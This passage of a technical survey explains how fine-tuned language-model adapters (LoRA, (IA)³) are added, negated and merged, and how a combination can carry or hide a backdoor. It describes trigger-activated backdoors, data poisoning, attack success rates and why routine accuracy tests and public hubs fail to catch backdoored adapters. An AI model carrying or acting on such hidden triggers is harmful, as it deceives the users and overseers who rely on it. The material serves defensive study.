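# Combining fine-tuned language-model adapters by arithmetic, and the backdoors a combination can carry or hide

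## Adapters, task vectors and backdoors

Adapter arithmetic changes what a language model does by adding, subtracting and scaling small sets of trained numbers. Each set, called an adapter or module, holds the result of one round of training, such as the ability to answer medical questions, a writing style or a fictional character. A user attaches the module to a large general model that somebody else trained, and can combine several modules without further training. Because the arithmetic applies to every number in a module, it acts on both the advertised skill and anything else that training put there, including a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a particular word or pattern in the input triggers.

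### Training a small module instead of the whole model

A language model passes vectors of numbers through a stack of layers. Much of the computation in a layer is multiplying an input vector x by a weight matrix W to get an output h = Wx. Pretraining sets the weights using very large amounts of text. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as a few thousand solved programming exercises, shifting the weights so that the model does better on that kind of task.

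Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so each new task produces another model as large as the first. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that one saved copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, takes 350 GB and a hundred fine-tuned versions take 35 TB. Training GPT-3 takes 1.2 TB of memory, because the training algorithm also keeps running statistics for every weight it may change. The paper's method freezes the pretrained model, called the base model from here on, and trains only a small addition to it. This reduced training memory to 350 GB and the file for each task to about 35 MB, so a hundred adapted versions and the base model they share take roughly 354 GB.

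Training fewer parameters sacrifices little quality. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues got an average score of 89.0 from RoBERTa-large by training 0.8 million parameters. The published score for full fine-tuning, which trains 355 million, was 88.9.

### LoRA

Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves W alone and adds a second path beside it:

h = Wx + BAx

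If W has d rows and k columns, then A has r rows and k columns, and B has d rows and r columns. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than d or k. A squeezes the k numbers of the input down to r, and B expands those r numbers back to d. The product BA has the same shape as W, but it can only move the output along r independent directions. The method works to the extent that adapting a model to a task needs few such directions. Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model begins exactly where the base model stood. (Implementations also multiply BA by a constant scale, which the formulas here absorb into B.)

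A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size, has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 LoRA for this matrix has 16 × 4096 = 65,536 weights in A and the same number in B, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general count as the rank times the sum of the number of inputs and outputs, so doubling the rank doubles the number of weights in the module.

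Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, read the configuration files of 7,051 public LoRAs and found that their median rank was also 16. Three quarters of these LoRAs modify all seven large matrices in a transformer block, the repeating unit of a language model. For a base model with 8 billion parameters, the median LoRA file was 160 MiB, around 1% of the 16 GB the model itself occupies at two bytes per weight.

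An operator can run a LoRA in two ways. They can compute BAx separately for each request, which takes a little extra computation but leaves W unchanged and available to other users. Or they can add BA to W once and run the result as an ordinary model, with no loss of speed. Hu and colleagues point out that subtracting BA then recovers W.

### (IA)³

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, introduced a still smaller module. (IA)³ multiplies where LoRA adds. It takes some of the activations h, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on its way to an answer, and rescales them element by element with a trained vector l:

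h becomes l ⊙ h

An entry of 1.5 in l turns an activation of 2.0 into 3.0, an entry of zero sets it to zero, and an entry of one leaves it unchanged. Every entry starts at one, so the untrained module again has no effect on the model. Each block has one vector for the attention keys, one for the attention values, and one for the inner activations of the feed-forward network. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on other words in the text. T0, a model with 11 billion parameters, takes 41.5 GB to store, while the vectors for one task take 4.2 MB. The vectors for ten thousand tasks would therefore take about as much disk space as the model.

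(IA)³ acts on activations, but a user can fold it into the weights too. Multiplying a matrix's outputs by l gives the same result as multiplying its rows by l, so the module is equivalent to replacing W with l ⊙ W. The difference is (l − 1) ⊙ W, which is zero when l is all ones.

### The task vector

Every form of fine-tuning thus comes down to a difference between two sets of weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave that difference a name. If θ_pre stands for all the weights of the pretrained model and θ_ft for the same weights after fine-tuning, the task vector is

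τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

It has one entry per weight. A weight that was 0.30 before fine-tuning and 0.34 afterwards contributes an entry of 0.04. Anyone who holds the base model and the task vector can build a new model from them:

θ_new = θ_pre + λτ

The number λ is the merging coefficient. The formula gives the base model at λ = 0, the fine-tuned model at λ = 1, and a point halfway between them at λ = 0.5. Ilharco and colleagues found that people can also add several task vectors or subtract one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) extended both operations to LoRA and (IA)³ in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*.

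A LoRA file already stores the task vector in compressed form, so no subtraction is needed. For each matrix the LoRA modifies, the fine-tuned weights are W + BA and the base weights are W, so the difference is BA. The task vector of the whole model consists of these products, with zeros everywhere else.

A difference has its intended effect only when it is added to the weights it came from. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) reports on a LoRA whose page on a public hub listed it as suitable for Meta's Llama 3.1, although its author had trained it on the earlier Llama 3. The two models have matrices of the same shape, so the file loads without an error, but on Llama 3.1 it produced large changes that looked like noise. Including it in a plain sum of four adapters lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 21.7 percentage points, compared with 9.2 points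 when a matching adapter took its place.

### Backdoors, and why ordinary tests miss them

That wrong-base adapter did visible damage that a routine test would find. A backdoor is planted behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. In *BadNets*, an early study of the problem, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an image classifier that read American street signs normally but mistook a stop sign with a certain sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. They poisoned the training data by mixing in examples that paired the trigger with a wrong answer. Backdoors also work in text. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that gives the right capital city even when the user suggests a wrong one. A short phrase at the start of the prompt makes it agree with the user instead.

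Researchers test a backdoored adapter by measuring its attack success rate (ASR) and its clean accuracy. Suppose a hotel downloads an adapter that sorts guests' emails into complaints and enquiries, and its author trained it to file any email containing the word "marmalade" as an enquiry. To measure the ASR, the hotel would insert the word into 200 complaints and count how many the adapter files as enquiries. If it files 190 that way, the ASR is 95%. The test uses only complaints because the adapter should file real enquiries as enquiries even without the trigger. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary emails, without the trigger, that the adapter sorts correctly. If it sorts 920 out of 1,000 correctly, its clean accuracy is 92%.

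*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) formally defines attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy. F′ is the backdoored model, t(x) is an input x with the trigger inserted, and y* is the output the attacker wants. The ASR is the expected share of triggered inputs for which F′(t(x)) = y*. Clean accuracy is the expected share of clean inputs for which F′(x) equals the correct answer. An ASR needs a baseline. If the ASR is 95% but an adapter without the backdoor already files 8% of complaints as enquiries, the backdoor has added 87 percentage points.

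An accuracy test averages results over inputs that somebody collected without knowing the trigger. If one guest in 10,000 mentions marmalade, a test of 1,000 emails has about a 10% chance of containing the word, and one misfiled email would lower the score by 0.1 percentage points. The hotel cannot try every trigger, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words yields 100 million two-word phrases. It also does not know what wrong behaviour to look for.

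An attacker has every reason to keep a backdoored model accurate on clean inputs. In the setting of Gu and colleagues, the user tests a delivered model on private data and rejects it if its accuracy falls below a threshold. Their street-sign backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 1%, so a good score on the advertised task is almost no evidence against a backdoor. Further training did not reliably remove the backdoor either. After they retrained the American sign classifier on Swedish signs, it still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

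### How people share and combine adapters

Gu and colleagues already named online model repositories as a way for a backdoored network to reach its users. This route is less effective for complete language models because, as Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRATK*, hardly anyone downloads a whole model from a stranger when well-known companies give away tested ones. Users are more willing to try a stranger's adapter because it is small, is meant to improve performance at a particular task or supply a character to talk to, and can be swapped out in moments if they dislike it. Researchers have since backdoored such adapters in experiments.

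The largest public collection of adapters is on the Hugging Face Hub, a website where anyone can upload models. Liu, Zhong and colleagues counted the adapters listed there for four popular base models on 8 May 2025 and found that nearly all were LoRAs.

| Base model | LoRAs | All shared adapters | LoRA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 796 | 848 | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 783 | 850 | 92% |
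| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 896 | 936 | 96% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,836 | 1,909 | 96% |

*The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (Liu, Je and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Hub held hundreds of thousands of LoRAs across all base models by early 2026. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone had more than 1,000 fine-tuned variants. Kliukovkin's census of 24 November 2026 found 8,530 adapter repositories for seven base models. Only one of the seven also appears in the table, so the two totals can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Ten authors had uploaded 32% of the census sample, and 1% of the adapters received 30% of the previous month's downloads.

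Making an adapter takes little skill. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) shows how to attach a new LoRA to a model with two additional commands in PEFT, Hugging Face's library for small trained modules. PEFT also has a built-in function for merging, or combining several modules into one set of weights.

Running several adapters on one server is also routine. Serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang load and unload adapters while they run and handle requests for different adapters side by side. The adapters are combined only when a user merges them or applies several to the same request. The best public evidence on how often that happens comes from image generation. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) examines 68,195 processing records from Alibaba's commercial image-generation service. Of these, 22.3% loaded at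 least one adapter and 1.6% loaded several, with a maximum of six, so about one in fourteen of the records that used adapters combined them. For language models, Kliukovkin found no public request records that identify the adapters, and the corresponding share is unknown.

Users generally know very little about the adapters they combine. They can download an adapter but usually not the data behind it, a limit that Liu, Je and colleagues had to work around in their study of 958 public LoRAs. Even an adapter's basic description is often wrong. Aharon and colleagues drew 80 public LoRAs at random and checked whether the base model named in the configuration file was exactly the model in question, and whether the product BA was large enough to have any effect. Six of the 80 passed. Among those that loaded, 66% had a mismatched base model. One adapter offered as a coding specialist changed the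 weights so little that its output matched the base model's to within rounding error.

These checks catch careless mistakes, but a backdoored adapter with the right base model and a normal size passes both, as Aharon and colleagues note. Serving software does not solve this problem either. Kliukovkin reviewed 62 research systems for running many adapters on a shared model, and none addresses whether to admit an adapter from an untrusted source.

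## Adding and negating trained modules

Task arithmetic began with whole models. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one base model on different tasks and computed a task vector for each copy. They added vectors to give a model several skills, subtracted a vector to remove a skill, and combined three vectors by analogy to improve a model at a fourth task for which they had little or no data. Each operation yields a new vector τ_new, and they chose its coefficient λ by trying several values on held-out examples.

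### Results on whole models

To test addition, Ilharco and colleagues used CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, and eight classification tasks such as recognising cars, handwritten digits and types of land in satellite photographs. They divided the merged model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of a model fine-tuned for that task alone, so 100% means the merged model matched the fine-tuned one. Models made by adding two vectors averaged 98.9%, and the best model made by adding all eight averaged 91.2%.

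"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" conjectures that adding task vectors works because vectors from different tasks are nearly perpendicular. If τ₁·τ₂ = 0, adding τ₂ doesn't change how far the model has moved along τ₁. Vectors for related tasks, such as two kinds of digit reading, overlapped more. Even perpendicular changes can interfere in what the network computes, because a neural network is not linear in its weights.

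Subtraction sets τ_new = −τ. In the largest of three CLIP models, it lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size lowered target accuracy only to 60.9% but also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%. The ImageNet drop therefore seems to come from how far the weights moved, whereas most of the drop on the target tasks depends on the direction. Training the model to get the target tasks wrong lowered accuracy to 3.9% on those tasks and 16.3% on ImageNet.

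If four tasks fit the analogy "A is to B as C is to D", the vector for D can be estimated from the other three as τ_D ≈ τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A). For example, a vector for recognising sketches of lions can be estimated by taking the vector for sketches of dogs and adding the difference between the vectors for photographs of lions and photographs of dogs. In such experiments, accuracy on the missing group of images rose by an average of 3.4 percentage points, about as much as from collecting and labelling a hundred training images.

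Vectors from models that other people had fine-tuned helped less. Ilharco and colleagues found 427 models on the Hugging Face Hub that were compatible with T5-base, a small language model from Google. For each of four language tasks, they took a model they had fine-tuned and added the vector that did best on validation data. This raised the average score from 78.1 to 78.6. They suspect that some of the Hub models had been trained with high learning rates (large steps at each update). In their own tests, raising the learning rate harmed sums of vectors sooner than it harmed individual models.

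### Operators for LoRA and (IA)³

Zhang and colleagues carried these operations over to small modules. Their addition operator pairs the numbers at corresponding positions in two modules and adds them, with weights that sum to one:

θ_add = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

For LoRA, the rule applies to each matrix separately, so the merged module contains λA₁ + (1 − λ)A₂ and λB₁ + (1 − λ)B₂. Their product also includes mixed terms such as B₁A₂, which neither module contained. For (IA)³, the rule averages the scaling vectors, so corresponding entries of 1.5 and 0.9 merge to 1.2 at λ = 0.5. The weights λ and 1 − λ matter here because a plain sum of two untrained (IA)³ modules would have entries of 1 + 1 = 2 and would double every activation it scaled.

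Negation takes more care. A module affects the model through the change Δh that it makes to an activation h, so a negated module has to produce h − Δh where the original produced h + Δh. LoRA's change is BAx. Reversing the sign of every number in the file gives (−B)(−A)x = BAx, which is the same change as before. Zhang and colleagues therefore reverse B and leave A alone:

{A, B} becomes {A, −B}

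Reversing only A would do equally well. The change that (IA)³ makes is (l − 1) ⊙ h. Setting l_neg − 1 equal to −(l − 1) gives

l_neg = 2 − l

Negation changes an entry of 1.5 to 0.5, so an activation of 2.0 becomes 1.0 instead of 3.0. An entry that training left at 1 stays at 1. The negated module replaces the original module on the base model. Applying both (IA)³ modules in sequence would multiply the activation by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which would not restore its original value.

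Zhang and colleagues also tried the naive method of reversing every sign. With a LoRA trained on toxic comments, the model wrote toxic text exactly as often as with the original module. With (IA)³, this reverses the activations themselves, which broke the model. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 16.44 for the base model to 843.83.

They expected addition to work because models fine-tuned from the same starting point often lie in the same low-error region of weight space. Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, write this property as

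L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) ≤ max(L(θ_A), L(θ_B)) + ε, for λ between 0 and 1

where L is a model's error and ε is small. Any point on the straight line between the two models is then hardly worse than the worse of the two. The inequality covers only points between the models. Negation moves the weights past the base model, on the opposite side from the fine-tuned one, so only experiments can tell whether the rest of the model survives it.

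### Merging two modules

In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues merged modules trained on lopsided samples of the same task. They picked one label at random, put 80% of its examples in one half of the data and 20% in the other, and drew 1,000 training examples from each half. They trained a LoRA for RoBERTa-base on each sample and tested it on the ordinary validation data. For RTE, a test of whether one sentence implies another, one sample had 793 examples with the first label and 207 with the second, and the other had 198 and 802. The two LoRAs scored 72.2% and 69.0%, and the merged one scored 75.8%. A LoRA trained on the full dataset scored 79.8%.

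They did the same with seven other tasks from GLUE, and the merged LoRA always beat the average score of its two parts. On the six tasks scored by accuracy, the gain ranged from 0.2 to 5.2 percentage points. The merged LoRA did not always beat the better part, however. On SST-2, a task of classifying the sentiment of film reviews, it only matched the better part's 92.2%.

Some of the gain may also come from the choice of λ. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02, chose among them on validation data and reported validation scores. If they chose λ and measured the scores on the same examples, a merged module could not score below the better of its parts, because λ = 0 and λ = 1 reproduce the parts. The samples are also small. RTE has 277 validation examples, so the rise from 72.2% to 75.8% amounts to ten more correct answers.

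Merging modules for different tasks reduced accuracy somewhat on each. The second experiment combined LoRAs for RTE and MNLI, a larger dataset that also tests whether one sentence follows from another but allows three answers. The base model was T5-base, and both tasks were written as questions so that one model could answer either. The RTE LoRA scored 81.2% on its own task and the MNLI LoRA 86.8%. The merged module scored 78.7% on RTE and 86.3% on MNLI. It averaged 82.5% over both tasks, compared with 81.3% for the MNLI LoRA, the better of the two single modules.

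MNLI and RTE are a favourable pair for merging. The tasks are so alike that the MNLI LoRA scored 75.8% on RTE without training on it, and Zhang and colleagues chose them because earlier work on whole models had found that this pair gained most from merging. Even so, the merged (IA)³ vectors scored 75.1% on RTE and 85.8% on MNLI, the same as the MNLI module alone.

### Negating a toxic module

Removing a behaviour by negation starts with training a module that produces it. Zhang and colleagues trained modules for GPT-2 large, an early OpenAI model, on 32,464 online comments with high toxicity scores. They then negated each module, attached it to the original GPT-2 and generated 1,000 sentences, which a separate classifier scored for toxicity. The unmodified model generated toxic sentences 5.8% of the time.

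| Trained on toxic comments | Toxic outputs | Toxic outputs after negation | Perplexity after negation | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 50.2% | 2.0% | 16.94 | 0.5 |
| LoRA | 34.3% | 0.1% | 16.67 | 1.0 |
| (IA)³ | 20.5% | 0.9% | 16.92 | 0.6 |

Zhang and colleagues used the largest λ that raised perplexity by no more than 0.5 above the base model's 16.44. Within that limit, they could subtract the full LoRA module but only half of the whole-model vector. They conjecture that subtracting modules does less unintended damage because modules alter fewer parameters.

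A rate of 0.1% is one sentence in 1,000. All 1,000 continued the same opening phrase, so the experiment shows a large drop for that phrase but not how the model would respond to other prompts. The method also needs examples of the behaviour to train on. These were easy to get for toxicity, but getting them is the main difficulty when researchers use negation against a backdoor whose trigger they do not know.

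### Analogies and a larger model

Zhang and colleagues tested analogies on sentiment classification. Suppose somebody has Amazon product reviews labelled as positive or negative, but only unlabelled restaurant reviews from Yelp. They can train one module to classify the Amazon reviews, and two more to predict the text of each set of reviews, which needs no labels. The classifier for Yelp is then

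θ_Yelp classifier = λθ_Amazon classifier + (1 − λ)(θ_Yelp text − θ_Amazon text)

The bracketed term is meant to capture how restaurant reviews differ from product reviews. With T5-small as the base model, the Amazon LoRA classified 94.76% of Yelp reviews correctly, the analogy raised this to 95.83%, and a LoRA trained on labelled Yelp reviews reached 96.82%. In the opposite direction, the analogy raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 91.03% to 91.94%. With the larger T5-base, it added 0.26 percentage points on Yelp and nothing on Amazon. With (IA)³ instead of LoRA, the analogy produced a statistically significant gain in only one of the four settings.

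The last experiment used a model closer to a modern chatbot. Alpaca-LoRA is an adapter that teaches Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues continued training it on 26,792 instructions paired with toxic replies, and then subtracted the change that this extra training had made:

θ_merged = θ_Alpaca − λ(θ_toxic − θ_Alpaca)

Because the toxic module starts from Alpaca-LoRA, the bracketed term should leave out most of the ability to follow instructions. At λ = 0.4, the share of toxic replies to 100 toxic instructions fell from 20% to 6%. Neither the original nor the detoxified module gave toxic replies to 100 ordinary instructions. The human raters were the authors, who saw the replies in random order. They preferred the detoxified module on toxic instructions by 36% to 24%, with the rest ties, but preferred the original on ordinary instructions by 31% to 27%. GPT-4's helpfulness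 scores rose from 6.85 to 7.13 out of 10 on toxic instructions and fell from 7.87 to 7.63 on ordinary ones.

### Choosing λ and starting from different random numbers

These methods need no further training, but they do need data, because the user has to try different values of λ and measure the result of each. The best value depends on the modules and the purpose, and in the toxicity experiments it ranged from 0.4 to 1.0. Changing λ can also affect one skill much more than another. When Zhang and colleagues varied it in the merger of RTE and MNLI, accuracy on RTE stayed fairly steady while accuracy on MNLI changed a great deal.

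In most of their merges, Zhang and colleagues also gave both LoRAs the same random starting values in A, an advantage that adapters trained by strangers lack. When they repeated the split-data experiment with different starting values, the average gain over the six tasks scored by accuracy fell from 1.65 to 1.18 points. The gain shrank from 2.11 to 0.29 points on MNLI but grew from 0.98 to 1.47 on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing. (IA)³ avoids this problem because its values always start at one.

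Zhang and colleagues warn that a combination may inherit the biases and safety problems of its modules. They add that a toxic module used to detoxify a model might in some cases add toxicity to it, although they saw no sign of this. Their operators do not prevent either problem.

### Adding adapters to newer models

Later studies on larger models found that addition helps when the modules are closely related to the task, and otherwise does little. In *Language and Task Arithmetic with Parameter-Efficient Layers for Zero-Shot Summarization*, Chronopoulou, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2024) trained LoRAs for Google's PaLM 2 to summarise news in eleven languages. They tested them on eleven others, scoring each summary by its overlap with a human one. Averaging all the LoRAs gave a score of 25.4, slightly below the 25.5 from picking the single best LoRA for each language. Averaging only the LoRAs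 for languages related to the target gave 26.0, compared with 25.6 for one LoRA trained on all the languages together.

Merging whatever happens to be available gives smaller gains. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took twelve publicly shared fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, merged random subsets of them and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. These were complete models, so the arithmetic was that of Ilharco and colleagues. Averaged over the four base models, plain task arithmetic gave these results:

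| Models merged | Merges that beat the base model | Mean change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

Three quarters of the fine-tuned models did worse than their base model on this broad set of tests. Merging two of them was about as likely to hurt as to help, and larger merges gained at most about one point on average. Hitit and colleagues also tried five more elaborate methods. Two that reshape the vectors to reduce conflicts did worse as the number of models grew, and one of these lost 5.36 points when merging all twelve. They argue that task arithmetic did better because it in effect averages the vectors, and averaging conflicting changes keeps the merged model close to the base model.

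Results with public LoRAs are similar. Liu, Je and colleagues used 100 labelled examples from each of 62 tasks to tune the coefficients for merging LoRAs from a pool of 958. The merged modules did better than the base model, but merging offered little improvement over training a new LoRA on the same 100 examples. When the pool included this new LoRA, choosing the others at random worked about as well as choosing them by their relevance to the task. Replacing the others with LoRAs made of random numbers also gave similar scores. They conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from regularisation, meaning that the added material keeps the new LoRA from fitting its few examples too closely, without passing on any skill. Skills did transfer when they built a pool of LoRAs that were highly relevant to the tasks and trained in a consistent way, which are conditions like those under which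 Zhang and colleagues had tested addition.

Many public adapters also add little to the base model's skill. Aharon and colleagues tested four individually before merging them. The mathematics adapter raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 15.4% to 16.4%, a gain of five problems, but lowered accuracy on the easier GSM8K by 4.7 points. The coding adapter scored 3.0 points below the base model on a coding test, a difference within the noise. None of the four clearly improved accuracy on GSM8K, so the most that could be expected of a merge there was to match the base model's score.

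A fair test of addition also has to separate the effect of combining two adapters from that of scaling one of them down. *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) merged one LoRA trained on the language of Portuguese oil-well drilling reports with another trained to answer questions about them, and also ran each LoRA alone at the strength it had in the merge. In one case, a merge with 90% of its weight on the question-answering LoRA did almost exactly as well as that LoRA alone at 90% or full strength. When the reports LoRA had at least half the weight (λ ≥ 0.5), the merge did worse than either LoRA alone at the same strength. The effect differed between base models. Zhang and colleagues compared their merges only with modules at full strength, so their gains may include some effect of scaling.

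### Contrasts and subtraction on newer models

Subtraction has been more useful as a way to isolate one ingredient of training. A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including the subject matter and the format of the examples. If two models start from the same base and train on similar data, but only one of them acquires the behaviour of interest, then subtracting one from the other cancels the changes they share. This contrastive arithmetic needs no access to the base model, because θ_pre drops out:

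θ₁ − θ₂ = (θ_pre + τ₁) − (θ_pre + τ₂) = τ₁ − τ₂

Chronopoulou and colleagues used such a contrast to summarise text in languages for which they had no example summaries. They started with a LoRA trained on English summaries. Adding a LoRA trained on ordinary text in the target language raised the average score only from 24.2 to 24.4. Also subtracting a LoRA trained on ordinary English text raised it to 25.0, which they attribute to weakening the model's tendency to write in English. Scores improved in all eleven languages, but Ukrainian, which rose from 17.4 to 20.9, accounts for about two fifths of the total gain.

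Zbeeb and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning. They took two public versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model that had trained on the questions in GSM8K, one by imitating worked solutions and the other also by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good solutions of its own. They subtracted the first version's weights from the second's and added the resulting vector to the standard chat version. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 45.1% to 47.7%. Subtracting the vector instead lowered accuracy to 33.4%. The fall is larger than the rise but is weaker evidence that the vector holds reasoning ability, since many changes to a model's weights make it worse at mathematics.

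Accuracy reached 50.0% when the prompt also told the model to think step by step. Zbeeb and colleagues compared four set-ups, but none gave the unmodified chat model that instruction, so it is unclear how much of the extra gain the wording alone would have produced. With the instruction, accuracy was lower when the vector was applied at half strength (47.2%) or one and a half times full strength (48.1%). These figures all come from single runs, and the benefit varied. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the vector alone added 10.2 points to the smaller model's score and 0.9 to that of a model with 7 billion parameters.

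The same method can adjust how a model writes. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues subtract a model trained on one style from a model trained on a contrasting style, then add the difference to a base model. The coefficient on the difference sets the strength of the style.

Using subtraction to remove a behaviour remains laborious, because a vector works only on the model it came from. *UniDetox* (2025) compared ways of detoxifying language models and found that task arithmetic was effective, but its strength varied from model to model. Each model needed its own toxic version and its own tuning. *MAAT* (2026) makes the subtraction more selective. It scores the r columns of LoRA's B matrix by how much they contribute to the material the model should forget, subtracts only from the highest-scoring half, and later trains the module again to repair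 what it should have kept. The subtraction leaves the A matrix unchanged, as does Zhang and colleagues' operator.

Whether subtraction spares neighbouring skills depends on the skills. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) reports tests on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Subtracting a skill's vector made the robot fail that task in all 20 attempts. But only two of five pairs of skills had a subtraction strength that removed one skill and preserved the other. Adding the two vectors did not achieve this in any pair, even though it raised the model's error in predicting recorded actions by only 0.05, less than subtraction did. Prediction error was therefore a poor guide to what the robot could still do. Perplexity, which Zhang and colleagues used to limit λ, is a similar kind of prediction error.

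## What the sum contains: factors, products and cross terms

There are two ways to add two LoRAs, and they produce different models. Factor-wise addition, which Zhang and colleagues used, adds the A matrices and adds the B matrices, then multiplies the two sums. Product-wise addition computes each LoRA's product BA first, then adds the products. Since BA is a LoRA's task vector, product-wise addition is the exact counterpart of what Ilharco and colleagues did with whole models.

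### Where the cross terms come from

The following is an original derivation from those definitions. With weights λ and 1 − λ, factor-wise addition gives

(λB₁ + (1 − λ)B₂)(λA₁ + (1 − λ)A₂) = λ²B₁A₁ + (1 − λ)²B₂A₂ + λ(1 − λ)(B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

while product-wise addition gives

λB₁A₁ + (1 − λ)B₂A₂

At λ = 0.5, the factor-wise result contains each module at a quarter of its strength instead of half, plus the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, also at a quarter strength. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026), which merges two LoRAs that grade text, gives the same expansion and notes that the cross terms "are not task updates". Training fitted B₁ to the outputs of A₁, but as *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) points out, B₁ is not guaranteed to work on the outputs of A₂. Nobody trained or tested B₁A₂, which matters for safety as well as accuracy.

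A factor-wise sum of n LoRAs has n terms that each belong to one module and n(n − 1) cross terms, so eight LoRAs produce 56 cross terms. Averaging the factors of eight LoRAs equally gives each module's own term a coefficient of 1/64, compared with 1/8 when the products are averaged. Scaling up the result restores the modules' strength but enlarges the cross terms by the same factor.

Subtracting the product-wise result from the factor-wise one shows when the two agree:

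difference = −λ(1 − λ)(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) derives the equivalent formula for any number of modules. The difference is zero if A₁ = A₂, because then both methods give (λB₁ + (1 − λ)B₂)A. This helps explain why merging works better when LoRAs share starting values. Two LoRAs that start from the same random A still have similar A matrices after training if training moves A only a little, whereas two independent random matrices are far apart from the start. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, different starting values reduced the average gain from merging but didn't eliminate it. Their choice of λ may have limited the reduction, since the factor λ(1 − λ) has a maximum of 0.25, at λ = 0.5, and shrinks to zero as λ approaches 0 or 1.

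(IA)³ has no such problem. A weighted average of two scaling vectors satisfies

λl₁ + (1 − λ)l₂ − 1 = λ(l₁ − 1) + (1 − λ)(l₂ − 1)

and the module's change to an activation is proportional to l − 1. Averaging the vectors therefore averages the changes, with nothing left over. This holds only if the weights sum to one, which is also what Hugging Face's *Model merging* guide recommends for (IA)³. Exact addition does not guarantee that both skills survive, however: Zhang and colleagues' merged (IA)³ module did no better on either task than one of its parts.

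### A two-by-two example

An original example makes the difference visible. Take two LoRAs of rank one for a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

B₁ = (1, 0)ᵀ, A₁ = (1, 0)
B₂ = (0, 1)ᵀ, A₂ = (0, 1)

The first module copies the first input to the first output, and the second copies the second input to the second output, so they share no inputs or outputs. At λ = 0.5, the merged matrices are as follows.

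| | Factor-wise | Product-wise |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 |
| Bottom row | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0.5 |

Suppose the input is (1, 0), which activates only the first module. The product-wise merge outputs (0.5, 0), the first module's output at half strength. The factor-wise merge outputs (0.25, 0.25), so half of the response appears in a coordinate that the first module alone leaves at zero. For the input (1, −1), the factor-wise merge outputs (0, 0), although each module alone would give a nonzero output. The factor-wise merge multiplies a single column by a single row, so its matrix has rank one, while the product-wise sum has rank two.

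Subtraction fails in a more surprising way. Start with module 1, add module 2 factor-wise at full strength, and then subtract module 2 by the rule that Zhang and colleagues proposed, which adds {A₂, −B₂}. The B matrices combine to B₁ + B₂ − B₂ = B₁, but the A matrices combine to A₁ + A₂ + A₂. The product is

B₁(A₁ + 2A₂) = B₁A₁ + 2B₁A₂

so subtraction does not undo addition. In the example, the result has a top row of 1, 2 and a bottom row of zeros. The leftover 2 is twice as large as anything in either module. With product-wise arithmetic, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ − B₂A₂ leaves exactly B₁A₁.

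Subtracting module 2's matrices, B₂ and A₂, from the corresponding merged matrices would recover module 1 from this merge. But if module 2 was never present, the same operation adds its product, because (B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂) contains +B₂A₂. A user would have to know the merge method before choosing how to subtract a module.

### The same module in different files

Factor-wise addition has a deeper flaw. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so two files can contain entirely different numbers and still be the same module. *CopRA* (2024) writes this as

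BA = (BP)(P⁻¹A)

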